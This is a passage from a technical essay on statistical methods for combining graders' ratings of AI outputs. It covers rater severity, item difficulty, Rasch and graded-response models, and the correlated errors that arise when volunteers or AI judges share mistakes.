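| Fuller answer | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The terse answer has the higher overall pass rate. But if the two groups are at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale, the model ranks the fuller answer higher, because i_n depends on the predicted rating at 0, halfway between the groups.

That ranking depends on where the scale has its zero. If the larger group were at 0 and the smaller one at −2, the equation would fit the grades equally well, but the terse answer would rank higher, 95% to 75%. The grades alone therefore cannot determine the zero. Community Notes chooses it by penalizing large values of the unknowns, with a heavier penalty on i_u and i_n than on the factors. It thus attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, so a note needs support from different sides to get a high i_n.

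Since 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes. Volunteers rate these notes, and X uses the same rule to decide which ones appear, so this is a large-scale case of volunteers grading AI output. The rule favors broad acceptance, which makes sense for a note that everyone will see. It is less suitable for choosing a chatbot for accountants, who have little reason to care that other people find the answer "31 January" too short.

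## Severity, rating scales and difficulty

The Community Notes formula treats a rating as a quantity that generous users raise and strict users lower. The Dawid–Skene model treats the grades on a 1-to-7 scale as seven unordered labels, so it needs 42 separate error rates to describe a grader's habit of, for example, grading one point low. Models that use the order of the grades can estimate such habits from far less data.

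### Two graders, two points apart

Suppose a lenient grader adds a point to every grade and a severe one takes a point off. The lenient grader gives a response of quality 5 a grade of 6, and the severe grader gives a response of quality 5.5 a grade of 4.5. The worse response therefore gets a raw grade a point and a half higher.

If the two have also graded some of the same responses, the lenient grader's grades on those will average two points higher. Both graded the same work, so the gap must come from the graders. Taking a point off the 6 and adding one to the 4.5 gives 5 and 5.5, which restores the right order.

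The shared responses show the size of the gap between the two graders, but not how much of it is due to each. If the severe grader were accurate and the lenient one two points too high, the corrected grades would be 4 and 4.5. The order would be the same, but both responses would score a point lower. Models usually resolve this by fixing the average severity at zero, which is only a convention.

Graders also make random errors. If these have a standard deviation of one point, comparing two graders on eight shared responses estimates the gap in their severity with a standard error of half a point, and 32 shared responses reduce that to a quarter of a point. If the two share no responses and aren't linked through other graders, a severe grader looks the same as one who happened to get worse responses.

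### The many-facet Rasch model

Simple subtraction fails near the ends of the scale, because a lenient grader can't add a point to a 7. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in exam marking, instead describes the odds of giving one grade rather than the grade just below it:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the response, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion (accuracy, say, rather than fluency), and ρ is the grader's severity. The threshold τ_k is how hard it is to get grade k rather than grade k − 1. If θ is 1, δ and ρ are 0, and τ_k is 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5, so a grader choosing between the two grades picks the higher one 62% of the time. A grader with a severity of 1 picks it 38% of the time.

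The number of points that severity takes off a grade now depends on the quality of the response. On a five-point scale with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a severity of 1 lowers the average grade of a middling response (θ = 0) from 3.0 to 2.5. It lowers the average grade of an excellent one (θ = 6) only from 4.95 to 4.88.

Some graders avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called centrality. A version of the model with separate thresholds for each grader can represent this with thresholds that are far apart. If they are twice as far apart as in the example, a good response (θ = 2) averages 3.5 instead of 4.0 and a bad one (θ = −2) averages 2.5 instead of 2.0. This halves the difference between the two averages, although the grader is neither harsh nor lenient overall.

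The standard model gives each grader one severity, which applies to every response. Evidence from AI judges suggests that this assumption can fail. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to scores does not affect their correlation. A team that chose its judges by correlation would not notice the 219-point difference between the most lenient and most severe models.

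The models were also much harsher on the essays that humans had scored highest. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because some essays reach the top group through a lucky human score and any second score will tend to be lower. Sunkavalli therefore took American school essays scored by two trained humans, sorted them by the first human's scores and compared the models' scores with the second human's. The models were still harsher on better essays in two of the four sets, but one set showed no such pattern and another showed the reverse. So a single correction per judge would leave errors that depend on how good the essay is.

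The two trained humans differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the AI models were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Volunteers get much less training than those humans did, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to how much volunteers will differ in severity.

### Fifteen raters and nineteen sources of summaries

Correcting for severity can change which AI system ranks first. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed grades that OpenAI had collected for its research on summarizing text. Fifteen trained raters had graded summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7, producing 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 sources: human writers, the first three sentences of the article, and 17 versions of AI models.

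At least two raters graded each of 371 summaries. Quadratically weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Raters gave the same accuracy grade 68.5% of the time, and the kappas are low partly because most raters gave a 7 so often. Three of the fifteen raters were mostly severe, and one of those three also kept to the middle of the scale.

On the raw averages, the T5 model ranked first among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on summaries from the same news dataset and then one trained with human feedback. After the Rasch adjustment, two models trained with human feedback came first and second, ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresent how the systems compare, because some systems had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

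The study's design makes that explanation doubtful. Most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they took on, so a rater who was equally harsh on everything would have lowered all 19 sources together. Something else must account for much of the change. Individual raters' estimated severity varied from source to source, but this could be real or noise from small samples. The rating scale also matters, since one of the human-feedback models rose from third place to second under a statistical model with no rater terms.

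The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately to each source after they were unable to estimate a version covering all the sources. Adding the same number to every quality and every severity in a fit changes none of its predictions, so each of the 19 fits has its own arbitrary zero. Comparing qualities across fits requires aligning these zeros, and the paper doesn't describe how to do this.

No outside standard shows that the adjusted ranking is better than the raw one, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The study is good evidence that the choice of model can change a ranking. A team that sees such a change should find out what caused it before trusting the new ranking.

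### Scale steps out of order

The thresholds can also show whether graders use all the points on a scale. Suppose a question has three answers, "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", with thresholds at −1 and 1. For an item at 0, graders choose "neutral" 58% of the time. If the thresholds are instead 1 and −1, they choose it 16% of the time. "Neutral" is then not the most likely answer for any item, so graders are treating the question almost as a yes-or-no one.

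Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found this pattern in the ratings of nine AI models. The models rated 5,990 social media comments written by people, answering ten questions about how hateful each comment was. Nine of the questions had five possible answers. The thresholds were in no consistent order on three of these nine, which asked whether the comment dehumanized a group, called for violence against it or called for genocide.

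This was hard to detect from the agreement among the models. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for violence and 0.72 for dehumanizing language, though only 0.55 for genocide. Graders who switch from one end of a scale to the other at the same point agree very well, whether or not the middle answers are meaningful.

Thresholds can be disordered even when the ratings are correct, because a comment may either call for violence or not, with little in between. But averaging the answers as numbers from 1 to 5 assumes that a 3 lies halfway between the ends, and these data don't support that. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring answers. In the dataset, the genocide question had already been reduced to two answers because human raters had the same trouble with it.

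The models' severity also depended on the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, four of the nine models became significantly less inclined to choose the more hateful answers. For one of them, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. A team that rearranges its grading form midway through a project should therefore check whether severity has shifted before pooling the grades.

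### Responses that are hard to judge

Criterion difficulty in the Rasch model measures how hard it is for a response to earn a high grade. A response can also be hard to grade correctly. If a tax answer has a wrong figure in the middle of a long calculation, only graders who redo the sum will notice.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, built this into a model called GLAD, for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". For two classes, the probability that a grader chooses the right one is

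1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the grader's ability and β is how easy the item is. A grader with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1 and 62% of the time on one with β = 0.25. A grader with an ability of 0.5 is right 62% and 53% of the time. Exam models of the Rasch family work in much the same way, but as *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) points out, examiners know which answers are correct. GLAD has to estimate the correct labels along with the abilities and difficulties.

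A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows why difficulty can matter. Fifty simulated graders labelled 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Everyone was always right on the easy ones. On the hard ones, good graders were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid–Skene model and 11.2% for a majority vote. (The paper gives the ratio of good graders to bad as 25 to 1, but a majority vote of such a group would almost never be wrong. The published error rates fit the reverse, about two good graders and 48 bad ones.)

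The Dawid–Skene model does worse here because it averages each grader's accuracy over all images. Bad graders are right 77% of the time overall and good ones 97.5%, so the model gives one good grader the weight of about three bad ones. On the hard images, where the graders disagree, one good grader should count as much as 18 bad ones.

GLAD also did better on real data. Twenty paid Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and two certified experts in coding facial expressions supplied the reference labels. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs and a majority vote matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Always answering "not genuine" would have matched them on 64%.

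In GLAD, β is always positive, so a competent grader's accuracy never falls below 50%. The model therefore cannot represent a response that misleads most competent graders. The version for more than two classes also treats all wrong labels as equally likely, which *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) calls unrealistic. On a five-point scale, a grader who misjudges a response deserving a 5 would be as likely to give it a 1 as a 4.

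### Difficulty and ambiguity

Difficulty is different from ambiguity, although Whitehill and colleagues describe an image of infinite difficulty as "very ambiguous", and *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) uses the same words. The tax answer with the buried error is difficult because many people miss its correct grade. The answer "31 January" may be ambiguous, with no single correct grade, because careful people want different things from it.

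*Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) formalizes the difference. In GLAD, each item has one true label, which graders see more or less clearly. In the alternative, each item has its own distribution of labels. Each grader draws a personal label from that distribution, then reports it with some error. If 60% of people would sincerely pass an answer, the distribution is 60% pass and 40% fail, and even highly skilled graders will disagree.

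Graders' skill can therefore help distinguish difficult responses from ambiguous ones. If a response is merely difficult, the best graders should agree more than weaker ones do, and more time or a calculator should help everyone. If it is ambiguous, the best graders will remain divided. This test needs several grades from people whose skill is known from other responses. It also fails for extremely difficult responses, because GLAD predicts that even good graders will split evenly on them.

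In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used a different measure, called residual hardness. They fitted one Rasch model to the grades that three experts and five crowd workers gave 1,600 machine-written news summaries, and another to the grades given by 17 small AI models. A summary's hardness on a criterion is the average distance between the grades it received and those the Rasch model predicted. The rank correlation between the human and AI estimates was 0.37 for quality but only 0.09 for hardness. When they used only the experts and the larger AI models, it rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness.

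So humans and AI judges seem to find different summaries hard to grade. The AI models' grades were especially erratic for faithfulness to the article, and the human grades for coherence. However, each summary had only eight human grades per criterion, so the hardness figures are noisy, and noise alone would weaken the correlation.

Residual hardness doesn't measure ambiguity either, as Cong and colleagues warn. Their model gives each summary a single quality value for all four criteria. If a summary is beautifully written but false, the model will predict a middling grade for faithfulness, so the summary will count as hard to judge on that criterion even if all eight people give it a 1.

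### An ordinal model for small sets of grades

The Rasch model can correct a harsh grader, but it can't discount a careless one, because it assumes that everyone's grades follow quality equally closely. The graded-response model adds a number for this, called discrimination. The probability that a grader gives grade k or higher is

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − β_k)))

where θ is the quality of the response, α is the grader's discrimination and the β_k are the grader's own thresholds. Take a threshold of 0. A grader with a discrimination of 2 gives at least that grade to 88% of responses of quality 1 and 12% of those of quality −1. For a grader with a discrimination of 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the grade reveals almost nothing. A grader's weight in the combined score is roughly proportional to α².

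On a five-point scale, the model needs five numbers per grader (one discrimination and four thresholds), while the Dawid–Skene model needs 20. Ahn (2026) tested whether this helps when there are few responses to learn from, using *AGORA*, a graded-response model with a prior that pulls the discrimination of uninformative graders towards zero. The graders were five AI models of unequal quality, and the reference standard was human ratings. The table gives rank correlations with those ratings for two of the three datasets.

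| Method | Summaries, all 1,600 | Summaries, 50 | Dialogue replies, all 360 | Dialogue replies, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 |
| GLAD | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 |

The Dawid–Skene model was as good as AGORA with all 1,600 summaries, but barely better than the mean with 50, while AGORA kept most of its advantage. The Dawid–Skene model did worse with 50 summaries because its error tables had too little data. In those tables, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations, compared with 25% for the full set.

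The advantage over a plain average is less secure. Ahn also drew 30 random panels of five AI judges and gave each panel 50 items. AGORA beat the mean by 0.008 on summaries and 0.003 on dialogue replies, and tied with it on translations. The Dawid–Skene model did worse than the mean on all three. AGORA's advantage was much larger when some judges graded at random. As Ahn added up to eight such judges, the mean's correlation on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

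That last result is encouraging for volunteer projects, which can expect some careless graders. But Ahn's judges graded every item, while most volunteers grade only a few.

AGORA also assumes that quality follows a bell curve, which may poorly describe a chatbot with many excellent answers and a few terrible ones. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test related statistical models on benchmarks, where AI models are the test-takers. Some of the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Grading data differ enough from benchmark data that this result justifies checking AGORA for similar problems but not rejecting it.

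### Absolute grades and pairwise choices

When graders choose the better of two responses, their severity doesn't have to be estimated. A harsh grader is equally harsh on both responses, so the severity term ρ in the Rasch model cancels, leaving only the difference in quality, θ_A − θ_B. The Bradley–Terry model uses this difference to turn such choices into a ranking.

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on answers written from search results. Half of the answers came from paid writers and half from GPT-4o. Workers on the platform Prolific compared 1,352 pairs of answers on seven criteria, such as coverage and coherence, with five workers per pair. In a pilot, workers graded 47 single answers on the same criteria using four-point scales, with five workers per answer.

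Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.19 for the pairs. Scoring the workers' competence with MACE and removing roughly the lowest quarter raised it to 0.41. After the same correction, alpha for the absolute grades was only 0.21.

MACE estimates competence largely from agreement with other workers, so removing low-scoring workers was bound to raise alpha. They were removed from both formats, though, and alpha was still much higher for pairwise comparisons than for absolute grades. The comparison is also weakened by the small size of the pilot and by differences in severity, which lower alpha for absolute grades even when all workers rank the answers in the same order. A Rasch model might have recovered some of the information lost to those differences.

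Comparisons also don't resolve close calls. On 290 of the 1,352 pairs, the workers reached no majority on most of the criteria. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and agreed barely more than by chance, with an average alpha of 0.03. They chose the neutral option more often than the workers had, which suggests that many of the workers' choices on such pairs were nearly random.

The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly with the number of responses. Six responses make 15 pairs and twenty make 190, so large projects can collect only some of the comparisons.

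The main drawback is that a choice between two responses doesn't show whether either is good. If two chatbots both give the wrong tax deadline, one of them still wins the comparison. Anyone who needs to know how many answers are acceptable therefore has to collect some absolute grades. Having some graders do both tasks also makes it possible to check whether each grader gives the higher grade to the response they prefer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applies this check to AI judges.

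## Errors that graders share

Almost every model described so far assumes that graders make mistakes independently. Corrections for severity and difficulty account for some of what graders have in common, but they treat the rest as unrelated noise. When graders make the same mistakes for some other reason, the models count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### What conditional independence requires

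The errors of two graders, A and B, are conditionally independent if, among good responses and among bad ones,

P(A and B both pass) = P(A passes) × P(B passes)

If graders A and B each pass 20% of bad responses and their errors are independent, 4% of bad responses should get a pass from both. If the same bad responses fool both graders, that figure is 20%. With more graders, independence requires the probability of every combination of grades to be the product of the individual probabilities.

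Copying is the most obvious violation of the assumption that graders err independently. Volunteers who can see earlier grades may repeat them, and two volunteers who paste responses into the same AI assistant are copying from a common source without knowing it. Volunteers who have never been in contact can also share a misconception. For example, those who believe that UK tax returns are due when the tax year ends will all mark the correct answer, "31 January", wrong.

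Graders' errors can be correlated even when they share no false belief. Suppose every grader is right on the easy half of the responses, and on the hard half each is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Each grader is then right 80% of the time overall. But any two graders both err on 8% of responses, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all responses, because all their errors fall in the hard half. If half of the easy responses and half of the hard ones are good, the three-grader formulas derived earlier give an estimate of 86% for each grader's accuracy, instead of the true 80%.

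Medical tests also share errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) gives two common causes: every test detects severe disease more easily than mild disease, and some tests rely on the same biological mechanism. Similarly, volunteers may all miss a subtle mistake in a chatbot's answer, and two volunteers who use the same AI assistant may make the same errors.

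### One grader copies another

In the earlier example, three independent graders were each right 80% of the time, and half the responses were good. Each pair of graders had a covariance of 0.09.

Now let B copy every grade from A. Both pass the same 50% of responses, so their covariance rises to 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. C still works alone and has a covariance of 0.09 with each of them. The formulas give

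p(1 − p) × d² = 0.25 × 0.09 / 0.09 = 0.25 for A and B

p(1 − p) × d² = 0.09 × 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.0324 for C

The third moment is still zero, so the estimated prevalence is 50% and p(1 − p) is 0.25. That makes d equal to 1 for A and B, and 0.36 for C. The estimated accuracy is therefore 100% for A and B, and 68% for C, the only independent grader. The 68% is just the rate at which C agrees with A.

The model now assigns a probability of 100% to A's grade on every response, although A is wrong about one response in five. The correct probability is 94% when C agrees with A and 50% when C disagrees. The model's estimate of the share of good responses is right only because the true share is one half. If 70% of the responses were good, A would pass 62% of all responses, and the model would estimate that 62% were good.

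Occasional copying does less damage, but it also raises the estimates for the wrong graders. If B copies A on half the responses and grades the rest independently, the formulas put A and B at 91% and C at 72%. Pepe and Janes concluded in the published version of *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) that the estimates have no basis when independence fails.

### Three AI graders and 1,000 responses

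Published data on three AI graders show how large the errors can be in practice. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reanalysed labels from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, which are all now outdated. The models had marked 1,000 responses as toxic or not. Experts had decided the reference labels, under which 65% of the responses were toxic.

The three AI models often made the same mistakes. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses. If each model had erred independently at its own rate, all three would have missed 4.5%. All three wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless responses, compared with 0.3% if their errors had been independent.

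The data include the frequency of every combination of labels, so anyone can apply the three-grader formulas to them. The table compares the results with the reference labels. Sensitivity is the share of toxic responses that a grader flagged.

| Grader | Sensitivity, experts | Sensitivity, formulas | Specificity, experts | Specificity, formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 97% | 87% | 87% |
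| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Claude-2 | 35% | 43% | 86% | 89% |

The formulas estimate that 51% of the responses were toxic, 14 percentage points below the experts' figure. When all three graders miss a toxic response, it gets the same labels as a harmless response they graded correctly, so the model counts nearly all such responses as harmless. The model also reproduces the frequencies of all eight label combinations, so the error can't be detected from the labels alone.

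### Different models with a similar fit

A model can include dependence between graders in many ways, and the data may not show which is right. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that assuming the wrong form of dependence biases the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests the usual comparisons between models may not detect the mistake.

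Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* uses the results of six chlamydia tests on 4,583 women to illustrate the problem. One of its models gives each woman a hidden trait, such as the severity of an infection, that affects all six tests. Another, which Albert and Dodd had proposed, assumes that some women get the correct result from every test and that the tests err independently on the rest. Both ideas also make sense for chatbot answers, because some wrong answers are harder to spot than others and some are so obviously wrong that every grader marks them wrong.

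The hidden-trait model estimates that one of the tests, Syva-DFA, has a sensitivity of 75%, meaning that it detects 75% of infections. The other model estimates 86%. A chi-square measure of misfit is almost the same for both, at 48.6 and 48.7. A second measure of misfit, G², is 42 for the hidden-trait model and 76 for the other, so the choice of model depends partly on the measure used. The ordinary independence model fits far worse on both measures, yet its estimate of 84% lies between the other two.

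In Erosheva and Joutard's simulations, the best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the data. More tests would help, but *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on testing for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the two forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Few chatbot responses get more than ten grades. Albert and Dodd recommend publishing the range of estimates from several models, which at least shows readers how much the estimate depends on the choice of model.

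### Fit checks that point to the wrong graders

With four or more graders, a team can test the independence assumption by comparing how often each combination of grades occurs with how often the model predicts it. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, simulated data modelled on three medical studies and found that, at the usual sample sizes, such tests often miss violations large enough to matter. The standard versions are also unreliable when many combinations are rare. Ten graders can produce 1,024 combinations of pass and fail, so most would be rare or absent among 1,000 responses. A bootstrap, which simulates many datasets from the fitted model to see how much misfit arises by chance, works better in that case.

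Even when a check detects a problem, it may flag the wrong graders. Suppose the copying example had a fourth grader, D, who is also independent and right 80% of the time. The best-fitting independence model would still treat A and B as perfect and estimate that C and D are right 68% of the time. At that accuracy, C and D would agree on 56% of responses, but they agree on 68%. The model fits the copied grades perfectly, so the only pair the check flags is C and D, the two who worked alone.

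Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, found that this is the usual outcome. They simulated four tests, with tests 1 and 2 sharing errors among people who had the disease. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of test accuracy, prevalence, strength of dependence and sample size (500 to 5,000 people). They fitted the independence model and looked for pairs of tests whose results were more closely related than the model predicted.

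The most sensitive check identified the correlated pair, tests 1 and 2, in 12% of the datasets and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 65%. Its success rate fell from 15% to 9% as the correlation between tests 1 and 2 among people with the disease rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The check worked mainly when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, because the model's classes were then based on the two more accurate tests.

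The same check found some kind of misfit in 74% of datasets, but in only 59% of those with 500 people. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by 40. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only 18% of the time, and about 5% of the time with 5,000 people, because more data narrowed the intervals around wrong estimates.

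Some shared errors would go undetected with any number of graders. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's responses are good, 30% are obviously bad, and 10% are bad but so persuasive that graders treat them exactly like good ones. Each grader passes 80% of the good and the persuasive responses and 20% of the obviously bad ones. A two-class model fits these grades perfectly by putting the persuasive responses in the good class. Its estimates are then 70% for the share of good responses and 80% for the graders' specificity, when the true values are 60% and 65%.

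### Whether the model's uncertainty warns of mistakes

The Dawid–Skene model also gives a probability for each verdict, so a team might send only the uncertain ones to an expert. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested how well this works for panels of AI judges. They fitted the model to half of each dataset and used it to rank a separate fifth of the data by uncertainty. Then they checked the panel's majority verdicts against human preferences or an answer key.

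| Dataset | AI judges | Wrong verdicts, all responses | Wrong verdicts, most certain half | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 22.2% | 0.67 |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 12.2% | 0.67 |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 9.3% | 0.73 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 26.5% | 0.64 |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 20.0% | 0.55 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict is more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The model's uncertainty is useful for deciding which verdicts to check first, but it doesn't show which ones can safely go unchecked. On Chatbot Arena, more than a fifth of the most certain verdicts conflicted with the visitor's vote, although some of those conflicts may reflect taste. The figures for LLMEval² are very noisy because each test set had only 40 items.

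The model can't distinguish two responses that received the same grades from the same judges, so its AUROC on such responses is exactly 0.5, whether or not the judges share errors. Ba and colleagues' own method reached 0.69 by using information beyond the votes. It compares the probability each judge assigned to its verdict with the probability predicted from the other judges' answers. Where possible, it also measures how much the judges' answers change when the two responses swap places or the rubric changes. A volunteer project could collect similar information by asking graders how confident they are and by varying the order of the responses.

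### Volunteers who use AI assistants

AI assistants can make the combined grades less accurate even when they make every volunteer more accurate. If five independent volunteers are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If all five instead submit the grades of the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time, each volunteer is more accurate, but the majority vote is right only 90% of the time.

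The effect on the model's confidence can be much larger. In the earlier example, seven passes and three fails from volunteers who are each right 80% of the time gave odds of 256 to 1 that the response was good. If five of the seven passes came from the same assistant, which is also right 80% of the time, those five should count as only one. That leaves three independent passes against three fails, so the odds are even.

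Common quality-control methods can make this worse. A model that scores volunteers by their agreement with others will give the highest scores to those who used the same assistant, as it did with A and B. A project that drops the volunteers with the lowest scores, as Gienapp and colleagues did with MACE, would drop C first.

Agreement alone is also weak evidence that volunteers used AI. Two volunteers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of responses when they grade independently. If each takes grades from the same AI assistant, which is also right 80% of the time, for a random half of the responses, they agree on 76%. Two volunteers who don't use AI but are each right 86% of the time would also agree on 76%.

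Shared mistakes are more revealing, but finding them requires reference grades. In 100 responses of known quality, two independent volunteers who are each right 80% of the time would both misgrade about 4. If they copied every grade from the same AI assistant, they would both misgrade about 20, which is easy to notice. If each copied its grades for a random half of the responses, they would both misgrade about 8, and chance could explain the difference from 4. Even a clear excess wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because a misconception the volunteers share could produce the same pattern. Identical wording in written comments, or grades submitted faster than anyone could read the responses, would be better evidence.

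Asking volunteers to use different assistants helps only if the assistants make different mistakes. In the toxicity data, one of the three AI models came from a different company, yet all three missed the same toxic responses about three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

### Models that include dependence

The best-known general model of dependence between votes comes from the physics of magnets. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, apply it to AI judges. In an Ising model, the probability of a set of votes J_1, J_2 and so on (1 for pass, 0 for fail) within a class is proportional to

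exp(Σ_j h_j J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk J_j J_k)

where h_j reflects how readily judge j passes a response of that class, and W_jk how strongly judges j and k tend to pass the same ones. If W_jk is 1, a pass from judge k multiplies the odds of a pass from judge j by about 2.7. If every W is zero, the votes are independent and the model reduces to Dawid–Skene.

Accounting for dependence between graders can reverse a verdict even when their error rates are correct. Suppose graders A and B are each right 80% of the time, grader C is right 90% of the time, and half of all responses are good. A and B pass a response, and C fails it. If the graders err independently, the odds that the response is good are 4 × 4/9 ≈ 1.8, a probability of 64%. But if B always copies A, the odds are 4/9, a probability of 31%.

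When the couplings W are the same for good and bad responses, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. When the couplings differ, the pattern of agreement also helps distinguish good responses from bad ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which every judge passes half of the responses in each class, so no single vote carries any information. The judges tend to vote as a block in one class and split in the other. A rule based on how lopsided the vote is approaches perfect accuracy as the number of judges grows, whereas a method that assumes independence can only guess the more common class every time. The proof assumes the true couplings are known, but a team with no answer key would have to estimate them.

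Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results than the classical methods on three datasets covering relevance, toxicity and summaries, using six AI judges that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. This is encouraging for small panels in which every judge grades every item. Six judges form 15 pairs, so a model with separate couplings for each of two classes has 30 couplings to estimate. With fifty volunteers there are 1,225 pairs, and many of them may never have graded the same response.

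Small panels also limit how much dependence between graders a model can include. With four graders, the independence model leaves only six degrees of freedom, but a dependence term for each of the six pairs of graders in each of the two classes would add 12 unknowns. The analyst therefore has to choose in advance which graders may share errors, and fit checks are a poor guide to that choice.

The 2023 simulation of medical tests shows how well such a model can work when the choice is right. Each dataset had 500 people and five tests, four of which shared errors. When the errors were related among infected people, the independence model underestimated the specificity of the fifth test, the only independent one, much as it had penalized C. Models that allowed for this dependence were less biased and only slightly less precise, so the researchers recommend including dependence even when it is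 uncertain. But they specified in their models which four tests were related. A project might know which volunteers were trained together, but not which ones secretly use the same AI assistant.

### Editing responses to find shared biases

Changing the responses is another way to separate quality from whatever else graders respond to. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) starts from a proof that scores alone can be insufficient. In a simple case, one judge scores accuracy, another scores length, and these two properties vary equally and independently. The two judges' scores then look statistically identical, so no number of scores would show which judge to trust. If a team makes some answers longer without changing their content, only the second judge's scores will change.

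Their method has four steps:

1. Edit a sample of responses to change something that shouldn't affect their grade, such as the formatting, using either fixed rules or an AI model.
2. Have the same judges score the original and edited versions, and record how each judge's score changes.
3. Reduce the parts of the scores that respond most strongly to the edits.
4. Choose weights for the judges so that the combined score varies as much as possible between responses while changing as little as possible under the edits.

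Shin and Sala tested the method on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open AI models. They compared it with several alternatives, including CARE, which they had helped develop. CARE adds hidden factors for biases that judges share, and tries to separate them from quality using only the original scores. To do so, it assumes there are few such factors and few other links between judges. The better version of CARE beat a plain average on ten of the 12 datasets.

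VoirDire beat every alternative on 11 of the 12 datasets. Its largest gain was on Yelp reviews, where its average error was 0.508, 26.8% lower than CARE's 0.694. On the other five datasets with numerical scores, its error was only 2.5% to 5% lower than the best alternative's. On tasks with two possible answers, its accuracy ranged from 0.8 points below the best alternative to 5.3 points above it. So the edits usually help, but most of the gains are modest. Shin and Sala used a validation set to choose the types of edits and tune the method.

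The method assumes that the edits leave quality unchanged, which is plausible for formatting but less plausible when an edit shortens the answer. It also corrects only for features that someone thought to edit. If volunteers share a false belief about a tax deadline, no edit can reveal it without changing whether the answer is correct.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

A team can also drop the independence assumption and accept a range of possible answers. But Chen and colleagues prove that, without any other assumption, if errors may depend on one another in any way, the grades are compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%, because the graders might be responding to something unrelated to quality. Assuming that good responses tend to get at least as many passes as bad ones doesn't narrow the range, because both could still tend to get the same number.

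The range narrows once reference grades show that a grader's sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b. If θ is the prevalence and m is the share of responses the grader passes, then m must be at least aθ, because the grader passes at least that many good responses. It can be at most θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ), which is every good response plus the largest allowed share of bad ones. Rearranging gives

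(m + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ m / a

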